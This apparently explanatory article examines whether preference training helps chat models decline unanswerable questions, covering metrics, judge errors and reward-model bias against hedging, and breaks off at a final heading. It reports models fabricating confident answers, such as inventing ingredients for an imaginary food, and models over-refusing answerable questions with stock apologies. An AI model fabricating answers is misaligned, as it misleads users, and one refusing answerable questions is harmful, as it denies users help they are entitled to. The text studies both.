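# Does preference training make chat models better at declining unanswerable questions?

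## How chat models are trained and what an unanswerable question is

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained to reply to questions and requests. In part of that training, people compare two replies and pick the better one, and the model is made more likely to produce replies of the kind they picked. Some questions that users ask have no proper answer, because a fact is missing, the question assumes something untrue, or nobody knows. Researchers disagree about whether training on human judgements makes models better at handling such questions.

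Suppose a dog owner writes that the vet prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and asks how much to give. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to introduce its 20 test datasets. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has left out. A good reply explains this and asks what the dog weighs. A reply of "100 milligrams" assumes a weight of 20 kilograms that the owner never gave.

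The owner's question is unanswerable, which here means that no definite answer to it would be proper as it stands. The good reply declines to answer, which most researchers call abstention. Declining means withholding a definite answer by saying one does not know, pointing out the flaw in the question or asking for what is missing.

### Kinds of unanswerable question

Kirichenko and colleagues sort unanswerable questions into six kinds. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) still uses the same six.

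| Kind | Example | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Is this unsettled conjecture true? | States that nobody knows yet |
| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Points out that leopards have no wings |
| Missing context | How much prednisone does my dog need, at 5 mg/kg? | Asks for the dog's weight |
| Unclear intent | What is the legal drinking age? | Asks which country the user means |
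| Subjective matter | Is it wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings? | Explains that the answer depends on one's values |
| Events after training | Who won last night's match? | Explains that the training data end earlier |

Kirichenko and colleagues note that these kinds are not sharply separated. They distinguish an unknown answer from missing context by asking whether more detail would help. The dog question becomes easy once the owner gives the dog's weight, but no amount of detail would settle an open conjecture. Intent is unclear when the user doesn't specify what they want to know, whereas context is missing when they leave out part of the situation. Some unanswerable questions also become answerable later. A proof would make the conjecture answerable, and a web search would do the same for a question about last night's match.

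Missing context is easiest to see in arithmetic. For *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (2024), Sun, Yin and colleagues had annotators edit ordinary school problems until they no longer had a unique solution. In one, Samanta has 8 more points than Mark, Mark has 50% more than Eric, and the task is to find the total, but Eric's score is missing. If Eric has *e* points, the total is *e* + 1.5*e* + (1.5*e* + 8), or 4*e* + 8, so a model that replies with a single number has assumed a score for Eric. Sun and colleagues accept an algebraic expression as a sign that the model noticed the gap, which seems right, since "4*e* + 8" is about as much as anyone can say.

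A question with a false premise either links real things in a way that does not hold, as with the winged leopards, or asks about something that does not exist. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, made up names for foods, animals, medicines and sports and put them into everyday question templates. When they asked Claude 2, a model from 2023, for the main ingredients of "Iron Soy Jelly", it listed water, sugar, iron powder and soybean powder, with no warning that the food is imaginary.

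*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) builds a framework on the idea that a model that answers without sufficient knowledge has in effect replaced the user's question with a nearby one. For example, "100 milligrams" is a correct answer if the question is about a 20-kilogram dog.

The idea also helps with a borderline case, the reply that corrects the question and then answers it. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), treats ignoring or reframing a question as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) are more lenient with false premises and allow a reply to answer a corrected version of the question if it has pointed out the mistake. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because what matters to the user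 is being told that the question has changed.

Declining can also be partial. Wen and colleagues count an "I don't know" followed by a guess as declining, and Kirichenko and colleagues count replies that answer only part of a question or include caveats. These definitions are broad enough that a long, confident answer with one hedging sentence at the end could qualify.

### Questions that only this model cannot answer

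Other questions have an answer that the model doesn't know. An obscure historical fact, for example, may be recorded in a national archive but missing from the training data. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this model uncertainty, and they call a flaw in the question itself data uncertainty. They separate the two because the sensible next step differs. The model should use a search tool to find the archive fact, but it should ask the owner about the dog because no search will help. If the model says only "I don't know", the user can't tell which kind of uncertainty is involved.

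*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) describes the same distinction as one between two errors, giving a wrong answer to an answerable question and giving any answer to an unanswerable one. Many abstention methods estimate how confident the model is in its answer and withhold the answer if confidence is below some threshold. This is a reasonable guard against wrong answers, but it may not catch a false premise, because a model can confidently compare flying leopards with birds.

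Studies often group questions about things missing from a model's training with questions that nobody can answer, sometimes for a practical reason. Liu and colleagues wanted to study gaps in what models know, but nobody outside the companies that train the models can search the training data to find those gaps. So they asked about invented foods, which no model could have learned about. These questions stand in for gaps in a model's knowledge, even though nobody can answer them.

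The difference matters for training on human judgements. When a question is answerable, raters should prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", and they cannot tell whether the model knew the answer or guessed it. When a question is unanswerable, a good decline is the best reply, so raters should always prefer it if they notice the flaw in the question.

### Declining and policy refusal

Models also turn down questions that they could answer. A user who asks for a stranger's home address may get a refusal even if the address is in the training data. This is a policy refusal, which happens because the model was trained to refuse requests considered harmful or disallowed.

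*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) groups 16 categories of refusal under "cannot" and "should not". The "should not" side covers privacy, illegality, dangerous information, explicit material and tasks that the developer's instructions forbid. The "cannot" side includes invalid premises, several sorts of missing information, and requests beyond the model's skills or output formats, such as asking a text-only model for a picture. Some requests fall on both sides, such as asking that model for an explicit one.

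Wen and colleagues treat both sides as abstention. Their framework gives each query and reply three scores between 0 and 1: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its reply, and how well the query and reply fit human values. The system declines completely if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise it declines in part, using whatever rule the designer has chosen for combining the scores. This is sensible for building a chatbot but less useful for finding out what training has taught a model, because a rise in refusals could come entirely from the score for human values.

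Policy refusals are harder to tell apart from abstentions because the two can use the same wording. "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that" is a typical policy refusal, but the grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* accept that exact sentence as a proper response to a question with a false premise. A model that had only learned to give this reply more often would score higher under this rule, even if it were no better at recognising false premises.

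### From base model to chat model

Developers start by training a base model only to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Such a model has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if filling in a list.

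**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the base model to reply to prompts. Developers collect example prompts with good answers and continue the same next-word training on them, usually counting only errors in the answer, not the prompt. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe others copied, used roughly 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models. SFT teaches the model to imitate the example answers, so if all of them are confident, the model gets no examples of declining.

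**Preference training** comes next, and its original purpose was broad. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues observed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that larger language models were not automatically better at doing what users wanted, and could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. They addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two steps.

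In the first step, raters see two replies to the same prompt and choose one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, *r*. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

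If two replies have the same score, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. If one reply scores one point higher, raters should choose it about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

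This formula doesn't measure truth, so a correct reply scores well only if raters tend to choose correct replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also warns that the chosen reply is often only better than the alternatives shown. If both replies to the dog owner name a dose, the rater still chooses one, and the reward model learns from that choice.

In the second step, the chat model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy. In words, the policy maximises its average score from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

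maximise: average r(reply) − β × KL(policy, starting model).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for different replies have moved from those of the starting model, and the developers choose β to set how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without it, the policy will learn to write replies that score well but aren't what people want. Reinforcement learning can also only reward replies that the policy writes. If the model produced by SFT almost never asks for a missing fact, there are few chances to reward asking.

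Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, has the same objective but uses no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the raters' pairs, making chosen replies more likely relative to rejected ones.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the raters with a program that checks whether the final answer is correct, which works mostly for mathematics and code. If the program gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 points on average, while "the problem does not give Eric's score" gets zero. Declining never scores higher than guessing under this scheme, although developers can use a different one.

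After release, developers can also use user feedback for training. A user's choice between two replies has the same form as a rater's comparison, so it can be used in preference training. Replies that users liked can become new SFT examples.

In practice, the stages no longer follow a simple sequence. Lambert describes leading models as the product of many rounds of training, with developers keeping much of the detail private. Some developers, including Xiaomi for MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia for Nemotron 3 Ultra, now train several specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning, then teach one final model to match them all. It is hard to tell from the finished model alone which stage made it more or less willing to decline. Tülu 3 is valuable because its developers released the model as it stood after each stage.

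### The claim and its three readings

Liu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that SFT and RLHF generally improve the refusal of unanswerable questions, though their summary called the benefit marginal. Sun and colleagues went further a year later, writing that RLHF significantly improves a model's ability to avoid making things up. Both teams relied heavily on comparing Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, with its chat version. The chat version had been through SFT as well as RLHF, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of SFT. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) discussed whether models would learn to refuse unknown questions naturally during RLHF, and expressed doubt that general training of this kind was enough.

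If chat models do decline more unanswerable questions than base models, the difference has more than one possible explanation. Comparing the dog owner's question with a version of it that gives the weight as 20 kilograms helps to distinguish between these explanations.

On the favourable reading, training makes the model better at judging when to decline. Raters prefer a reply that asks for the weight to one that invents it, the reward model learns this preference, and the policy learns to check for missing facts. The model then asks for the weight when given the original question and answers "100 milligrams" when given the twin.

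A less encouraging possibility is that training only makes the model refuse more often. The model may have learned that apologies and disclaimers are safe, perhaps from examples about harmful requests, and may now use them everywhere. It would then decline both the original question and its twin more often than before. *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, notes that a high score on unanswerable questions could simply reflect a strong tendency to say "unanswerable".

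The third reading is that training rewards confident guessing. A definite dose looks more helpful than a question in return, especially to a hurried rater who has not noticed that the weight is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect a similar problem in reasoning models, with badly specified rewards leading them to give definitive, confident responses. On this reading, the model names a dose in both cases, and may answer the original question more confidently than the base model would have.

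To tell these readings apart, a study needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, and measures that separate good judgement from mere willingness to decline. More than one reading may be true of the same model. SFT could teach it to apologise while RLVR teaches it to guess, and a model that has learned to reject a question about a leopard's wings may still recommend a dose for a dog of unknown weight.

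## Telling better judgement from more frequent refusals

A model that replies "I don't know" to every question declines 100% of the unanswerable ones, so the share of unanswerable questions a model declines can't by itself show whether its judgement is good. It helps to also measure how often the model declines answerable questions, but some common ways of combining the two rates make a model's judgement look better when it has only become more reluctant to answer.

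Take three invented models. Each gets 100 unanswerable questions like the dog owner's and 100 answerable ones.

- Model A declines 30 of the unanswerable questions and 10 of the answerable ones.
- Model B declines 59 and 30.
- Model C declines 59 and 10.

Suppose a stage of training could turn chat model A into either B or C, both of which decline about twice as many unanswerable questions as A. B also declines three times as many answerable questions as A, while C declines no more of them than A does.

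### Recall, precision and F1

Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. It is 30% for A and 59% for both B and C, so recall doesn't distinguish B from C.

Precision is the share of a model's declines that were on unanswerable questions. It is 75% for A (30 of 40), 66% for B (59 of 89) and 86% for C (59 of 69). Precision depends on the mix of questions as well as the model. If C faced 900 answerable questions instead of 100 and still declined a tenth of them, its precision would fall to 40%.

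F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A has an F1 of 0.43, B 0.62 and C 0.70. But a model that declines everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, giving it an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than B's and close to C's. Kirichenko and colleagues compute precision, recall and F1 but concentrate on recall, because precision was high for most of the models they tested. This is reasonable as long as precision stays high, so readers need to check it each time.

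Papers can also use different formulas for recall. The survey by Wen and colleagues uses one that counts a wrong answer to an answerable question as a missed decline. If C got 30 of its 90 answers to answerable questions wrong, its recall by that formula would be 59 out of 130, or 45%. Teaching C more facts would then raise its recall even if it declined the same questions.

Liu and colleagues' 2023 study of invented foods and false premises used a simpler measure, the raw difference between the two decline rates. A model that declines everything scores zero, as it should. A scores 20 points, B 29 and C 49. But the measure misleadingly suggests that B improved on A by nearly half.

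### Discrimination and willingness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say "yes". Applied to declining, it assumes that each question gives the model some evidence that the question is unanswerable. The amount of evidence follows a bell curve for answerable questions and another of the same width for unanswerable ones. The curves overlap, but unanswerable questions give more evidence on average. The model declines whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

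Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(decline rate on unanswerable) − z(decline rate on answerable).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Willingness to decline is given by the criterion, c, which locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves:

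c = −[z(decline rate on unanswerable) + z(decline rate on answerable)] / 2.

A model with a lower c declines more readily. For A, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.76 and c is 0.90.

| Model | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | F1 | Raw difference | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 0.43 | 20 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| B | 59 | 30 | 0.62 | 29 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| C | 59 | 10 | 0.70 | 49 | 1.51 | 0.53 |
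| Declines everything | 100 | 100 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −2.58 |

B discriminates no better than A, because it is what A would become if training only lowered its threshold. The raw difference grew because bell curves are tallest in the middle, so moving the threshold towards the midpoint between the two curves adds more refusals of unanswerable questions than of answerable ones. With d′ fixed at 0.76, the raw difference is about 5 points for a model that declines 1% of answerable questions, and can reach almost 30 points for one that declines more often.

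The last row needs a correction because z(100%) is infinite. *Rhythmic Modulation of Visual Perception by Continuous Rhythmic Auditory Stimulation* uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of responses and 1 to each total. This makes small tests hard to compare with large ones, because a flawless model gets a d′ of about 5.2 on 100 questions of each kind but only 3.7 on 15 of each. d′ also varies by chance, with a standard error of about 0.2 for models like these on 100 questions of each kind.

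Real models differ in the way A and B do. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, looked at a benchmark that tests whether a model calls an external tool only when it should. Two small open-weight models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but the Gemma model rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the Phi model called it most of the time, often needlessly.

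Instructions alone can change how readily a model refuses. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied policy refusals by giving 13 models the same safe and harmful requests under different standing instructions. All 13 refused more readily when the instructions stressed refusing than when they stressed answering, and average c was 0.30 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. Most differences in d′ between kinds of instruction were not statistically significant. The study didn't test unanswerable questions, but it shows that a simple change of instructions can raise a refusal rate without improving judgement.

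In theory, moving the threshold does not change d′, but this is only roughly true of language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this by asking models whether texts were written by AI and changing the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. Across 72 comparisons, c moved by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14, in no consistent direction. An increase of about 0.1 in d′ after training is therefore weak evidence of better judgement, however many questions the study used.

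These numbers don't carry over from one benchmark to another either. Dong and colleagues point out that c is measured from the midpoint between two particular sets of questions, so using a different set moves the midpoint. They also found that c reflects habits unrelated to the evidence. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B looked cautious about acting mainly because they preferred the word "No". The researchers discovered this by reversing the question so that "No" meant acting. A habit of apologising could lower c in the same way.

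### Matched pairs

A high d′ can still mislead if the two sets of questions differ in topic. Suppose most of the unanswerable questions are about medicine and most of the answerable ones are about geography. A model that simply declines medical questions will appear to discriminate well.

Matched pairs remove this shortcut. Each unanswerable question comes with an answerable twin, such as the dog owner's question with the weight added, and paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model handles both versions correctly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents this way. A model that always declines or always answers scores 0%. One that declines at random with probability *p* gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

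Paired accuracy still depends partly on willingness to decline. If each model's declines on the two versions of a question were unrelated, A would get 27% of pairs right (0.30 × 0.90) and B would get 41% (0.59 × 0.70), even though their d′ is equal. Paired accuracy can also depend on ability, because some studies require a correct answer to the answerable version, so a model that is bad at arithmetic loses points. The most informative studies use matched pairs and report both decline rates, so that readers can calculate d′ and c.

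### Calibration

Many papers report calibration instead, meaning the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|.

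If a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 45 are right, its accuracy on them is 75%, which is 15 points below its confidence. If it gives another 40 answers with 50% confidence and 20 are right, there is no gap. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the answers, so here it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09, where zero is perfect.

A well-calibrated model can still be bad at choosing which questions to decline. If it assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to withhold. A poorly calibrated model may have more useful confidence scores. Suppose a model is right half the time, with 99% confidence when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. Its ECE is high, at 0.455, but declining whenever confidence is below 95% would withhold every wrong answer.

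Computing ECE requires reference answers, so Liu and colleagues could calculate it only on the answerable questions in their benchmark that had them. A good score on those questions doesn't show how the model handles unanswerable ones.

Confidence scores also don't show whether a model will decline a question. A model may report low confidence when a researcher asks for a number, yet answer anyway when a user asks the question. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* that how well calibrated a model appears depends on how researchers extract its confidence. Some methods train a separate predictor, so an excellent calibration score may reflect the predictor rather than the model.

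Their alternative, the Refusal Index, estimates the rank correlation between how likely a model is to refuse a question and how likely it is to get that question wrong. The model first answers a set of factual questions with the option to refuse, then has to answer the ones it refused. Pan and colleagues used four prompts to make five models bolder or more cautious. The standard deviation across prompts averaged 39% of the mean for refusal rates and 9% for the index. Asking for caution made the models refuse more often but had little effect on how well they chose which questions to refuse. The index works better for questions a model doesn't know the answer to than for flawed questions, because no forced answer to an unanswerable question can be marked correct.

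### How studies detect a decline

For every measure of declining, researchers must classify each reply as a decline or not. Benchmarks contain thousands of replies, so researchers automate this step, and their methods can favour models that rely on stock apologies.

**Keyword search** is the simplest method. Liu and colleagues searched for words that signal abstention, apology or denial, and reported close agreement with human judgement but gave no figure. The clarifying question "How heavy is your dog?" contains no such word, so a keyword search would probably count it as an answer. "I'm sorry to hear she's unwell. Give her 100 milligrams" is an answer, but it contains an apology and might count as a decline.

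Errors of this kind can distort d′ as well as the raw rates. Suppose model C declines in its own words and the keyword list catches only 30% of its declines. C then appears to decline 18 unanswerable questions and 3 answerable ones, which gives a d′ of 0.97. If further training teaches C to begin every decline with "I'm sorry", the list catches them all and d′ rises to 1.51, although C declines the same questions as before. Comparisons between base models and chat models are especially prone to this error, because models pick up such phrases during chat training.

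**Sentence similarity** is more flexible. A second model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences with similar meanings. The program counts a reply as a decline if it matches a set of typical declines closely enough. Sun and colleagues used this approach for their arithmetic problems. The result again depends on the reference sentences. If they are all variants of "the answer is unknown", a stock phrase will match well, but "4*e* + 8" will not match at all unless the researchers add a separate rule for it. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected the method because it misses much of the variety in good declines.

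**A judging model** reads the question and the reply and gives a verdict. It is the best of the three at recognising a request for the dog's weight, but its verdict depends on its instructions. With the instructions that Kirichenko and colleagues wrote, it also gives a bare apology full credit when the question has a false premise.

Judges also make mistakes, and they differ in their threshold for calling a reply a decline. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three judges with human labels, and all three were 88% or 89% accurate. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model they chose as their judge, caught 83% of true declines, against 77% for GPT-4o, but more of the replies it flagged were really answers. Its published scores imply that it mistook roughly 9% of answers for declines. If those rates applied to all of C's replies, the judge would count C's 59 and 10 declines as about 53 and 16, and C's d′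 would drop from 1.51 to about 1.05.

Their judge also sees the benchmark's own label for whether the model should have declined, with a warning that the label may be wrong. If the judge relies on this label in borderline cases, it will find declines mostly where the label calls for them, which makes every model look better at judging when to decline than it is. Gupta and Tanwisuth showed their judge only the reply. They also had it sort replies into six types, with clarifying questions separate from refusals, because other safety evaluations often count both as refusals. With similar categories, a study of unanswerable questions could report how many declines only apologized and how many asked for something. The judge would still need to see the question to tell whether the model had asked for the right thing.

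## What human raters and reward models prefer

Preference training can teach a model to decline unanswerable questions only if declines score better than invented answers. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that they score worse because raters penalise replies that admit uncertainty, so models learn to sound knowledgeable even when they lack the information to answer. In one of DeVilling's examples, a user asks when a package will arrive, and a chatbot with no access to shipping records replies that it should take three to five business days. *The Polite Liar* is a philosophical essay and contains no new data on what raters choose. Whether its argument holds depends on how often raters notice invented answers and how much they dislike declines.

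### When a fabrication pays

Suppose, for illustration, that raters give 1 point to an answer that looks right, −1 to an answer they can see is wrong, and −0.2 to a decline, which is mildly disappointing but harmless. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that ranks the three outcomes in the same order but doesn't rely on raters to mark the answers.

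Any definite answer to an unanswerable question is a fabrication. If raters catch it with probability *q*, it earns on average

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q.

A fabricated answer scores 1 − 2*q* on average, where *q* is the share of fabrications that raters catch, and declining scores −0.2. Fabricating therefore scores higher when *q* is below 0.6. If raters catch half of all fabrications, inventing a dose for the dog scores 0 on average, which is still better than the −0.2 for asking what the dog weighs. If they catch 80%, inventing a dose scores −0.6 on average, and asking is better.

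The more raters value a decline, the fewer fabrications they need to catch to make declining worthwhile. If a decline is worth *d* points, fabricating scores higher on average when *q*, the share of fabrications raters catch, is below (1 − *d*)/2. That threshold is half when raters are neutral about declines (*d* = 0) and a quarter when they give a good decline 0.5 points.

How likely raters are to notice a fabricated answer probably depends on the kind of question. Almost any rater will notice that a question about a leopard's wings has a false premise. But a rater who sees a neat dose calculation ending in "100 milligrams" may not notice that the owner never gave the dog's weight, and only a specialist may know that a conjecture is still open. The same raters could therefore teach a model to reject obvious false premises but fabricate answers when the flaw is harder to see.

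Similar arithmetic applies to answerable questions that the model may get wrong. If its answer is right with probability *p*, and raters always accept right answers, answering earns 1 − 2q(1 − p) on average. When *q* is below 0.6, guessing earns more than the −0.2 for declining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. When *q* is 0.9, guessing earns more only if it has a better than one in three chance of being right.

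Raters usually compare two replies instead of awarding points, as users do when they vote on the Chatbot Arena website, and this changes the result slightly. Suppose raters comparing a fabrication with a decline pick the decline if they spot the flaw and the fabrication if they miss it. The decline then wins with probability *q*, so a reward model fitted to these choices will score it higher only if *q* is above 0.5. Raters' mild dislike of declines no longer affects the result, because they don't record how much better the winner was. It would matter again if some raters spotted the flaw and chose the fabrication anyway.

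Even a slight scoring advantage for fabrications can make a model fabricate much more often. Training that fully optimises the objective described earlier (average score minus β times the KL penalty) multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(score difference / β). Suppose raters catch 45% of fabrications. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a fabrication then scores 0.2 points more than a decline. With β = 0.1, a common setting, training multiplies the odds of fabricating by about 7. A model that was equally likely to fabricate or decline before training would then fabricate 88% of the time.

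### How often people catch wrong answers

The closest evidence on *q* comes from users rather than raters. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game about obscure capital cities with help from an AI agent called Marvin. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing if they looked the answer up. In one version, with 25 players, Marvin gave five wrong answers with phrases such as "I'm sure". Players relied on these answers 73% of the time on average.

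If raters were as trusting as these players, *q* would be 0.27 and a fabrication would score 0.46 points, far more than a decline. The comparison is rough because Zhou and colleagues deliberately picked capitals that players were unlikely to know, and a paid rater may have more time and a search engine. But while a search engine would help a rater check a capital city, it wouldn't help them notice that the dog's weight is missing.

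The way evaluations present questions may make such omissions harder to notice. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers often ask human and model judges to assess replies to underspecified questions. One of its examples is "Is coffee good for you?", where a good reply depends on whether the user is pregnant or has high blood pressure. A rater who sees many such questions may come to treat missing context as normal.

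Developers also use language models as raters, but these models have trouble when the right choice depends on what a set of documents contains. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, tested 18 models on 2,000 such choices between two replies. The best model, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55% accuracy when a choice counted as correct only if the model picked the better reply in both orders.

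### Hedges in human comparisons

Zhou and colleagues also looked for a bias against uncertainty in the training signal. They used a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, to score replies to 183 questions of the form "What is the capital of X?". The replies used 30 phrasings that language models often produce.

| Kind of reply | Example | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | It's Nouakchott | 4.03 |
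| Confident marker | I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott | 0.82 |
| Hedge | I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott | −1.86 |

They then counted hedges in the four datasets behind this reward model, where raters had marked one text in each pair as better. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), so the raters showed no preference for them.

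Human raters' bias against hedging in these comparisons is much smaller than the reward model's. If each comparison paired a hedged text with an unhedged one, raters chose the hedged text about 47% of the time, a gap of 0.12 points in the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model scores plain statements 5.9 points higher than hedges, a gap about 50 times as large. If human raters had a bias that large, they would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time.

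Zhou and colleagues trace the overconfidence of chat models to raters' bias against uncertainty, but a bias of this size can't account for the penalty by itself. The test may have exaggerated the penalty. Capital cities have well-known answers, so a hedge adds nothing useful. The replies were also little more than the marker, while a hedge in the training data may be one phrase in a long text. Confident markers also lowered scores by 3.2 points compared with a plain statement, so more than half of the 5.9-point gap may be a penalty for adding any such phrase, leaving 2.7 points for expressing doubt.

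A small human bias toward plain statements could still matter. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.12 points would multiply the odds of a plain statement over a hedge by about three if training reached the optimum.

The models' own wording is consistent with some effect of this kind. Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, to express their certainty while answering multiple-choice questions. On average, 20% of the replies expressed confidence and 14% contained hedges, and 47% of the confident replies were wrong. They also found that OpenAI's davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which had been through SFT, hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, expressed certainty more often than it hedged. Llama 2's chat models showed the same reversal compared with its base models, but they differ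 from the base models by SFT as well as RLHF.

### Hedges in newer reward models

One old reward model and a list of capital cities are a narrow basis for conclusions about today's training. In March 2026, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues retested the OpenAssistant model alongside four newer ones in *One Bias After Another*. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The fourth came from the research institute AllenAI.

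The study used questions from four datasets covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning. Each question had a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in two ways: "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A good reward model should rank the plain correct answer first, then the hedged correct one, then the hedged wrong one, and the plain wrong answer last.

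All five models usually reversed the bottom of this ranking, scoring the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one, except for AllenAI's model on the general knowledge questions. In many cases, the models also scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one. When Fein and colleagues added a hedge to the correct answer only, the models' accuracy at picking it over the wrong one fell by 22.6 percentage points on average.

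| Reward model | Scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain one (range over four datasets) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points | 0.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 6–63% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 | −3.6 |

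The Skywork model in the first row leads RewardBench 2. On the mathematics problems, it scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one almost three quarters of the time. The OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues used lost the least accuracy, so the penalty for hedging is not limited to that one outdated model. Its small loss may partly reflect its weakness. In a separate test on school mathematics, it was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little accuracy to lose.

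Preferring a plain correct answer to a hedged correct one makes sense if the reward model can identify the correct answer. The preference should weaken when it can't, but it hardly did. Depending on the dataset, the first Skywork model scored the plain version higher in 93% to 100% of cases where it had ranked the answers correctly, and in 87% to 100% of cases where it had ranked them wrongly. Fein and colleagues also adapted a test in which Leng and colleagues had attached confidence scores to replies. In the adapted test, the correlation between the confidence label a reward model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer was modest at best (0.35).

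They then tried to remove the bias without retraining. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, *h*, from which it computes the score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over several hundred hedged answers and over the same answers without hedges. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *v* that represents hedging. Subtracting the part of *h* that lies along this direction leaves the rest of the list unchanged:

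h_new = h − (v · h) v.

The correction brought every model's accuracy loss to within four points of zero (last column of the table), and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The scores also depended more on whether the reward model had ranked the answers correctly. On the general knowledge questions, the first Skywork model now scored the plain correct answer above its hedged version in 74% of the cases it had ranked correctly, but only 23% of those it had ranked wrongly.

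This suggests that the penalty is largely separate and that developers can remove it without damaging the rest of the reward model. But Fein and colleagues did not train any chat models with the corrected scores, so it is unclear how much such models would learn to hedge.

### Hedges are not declines

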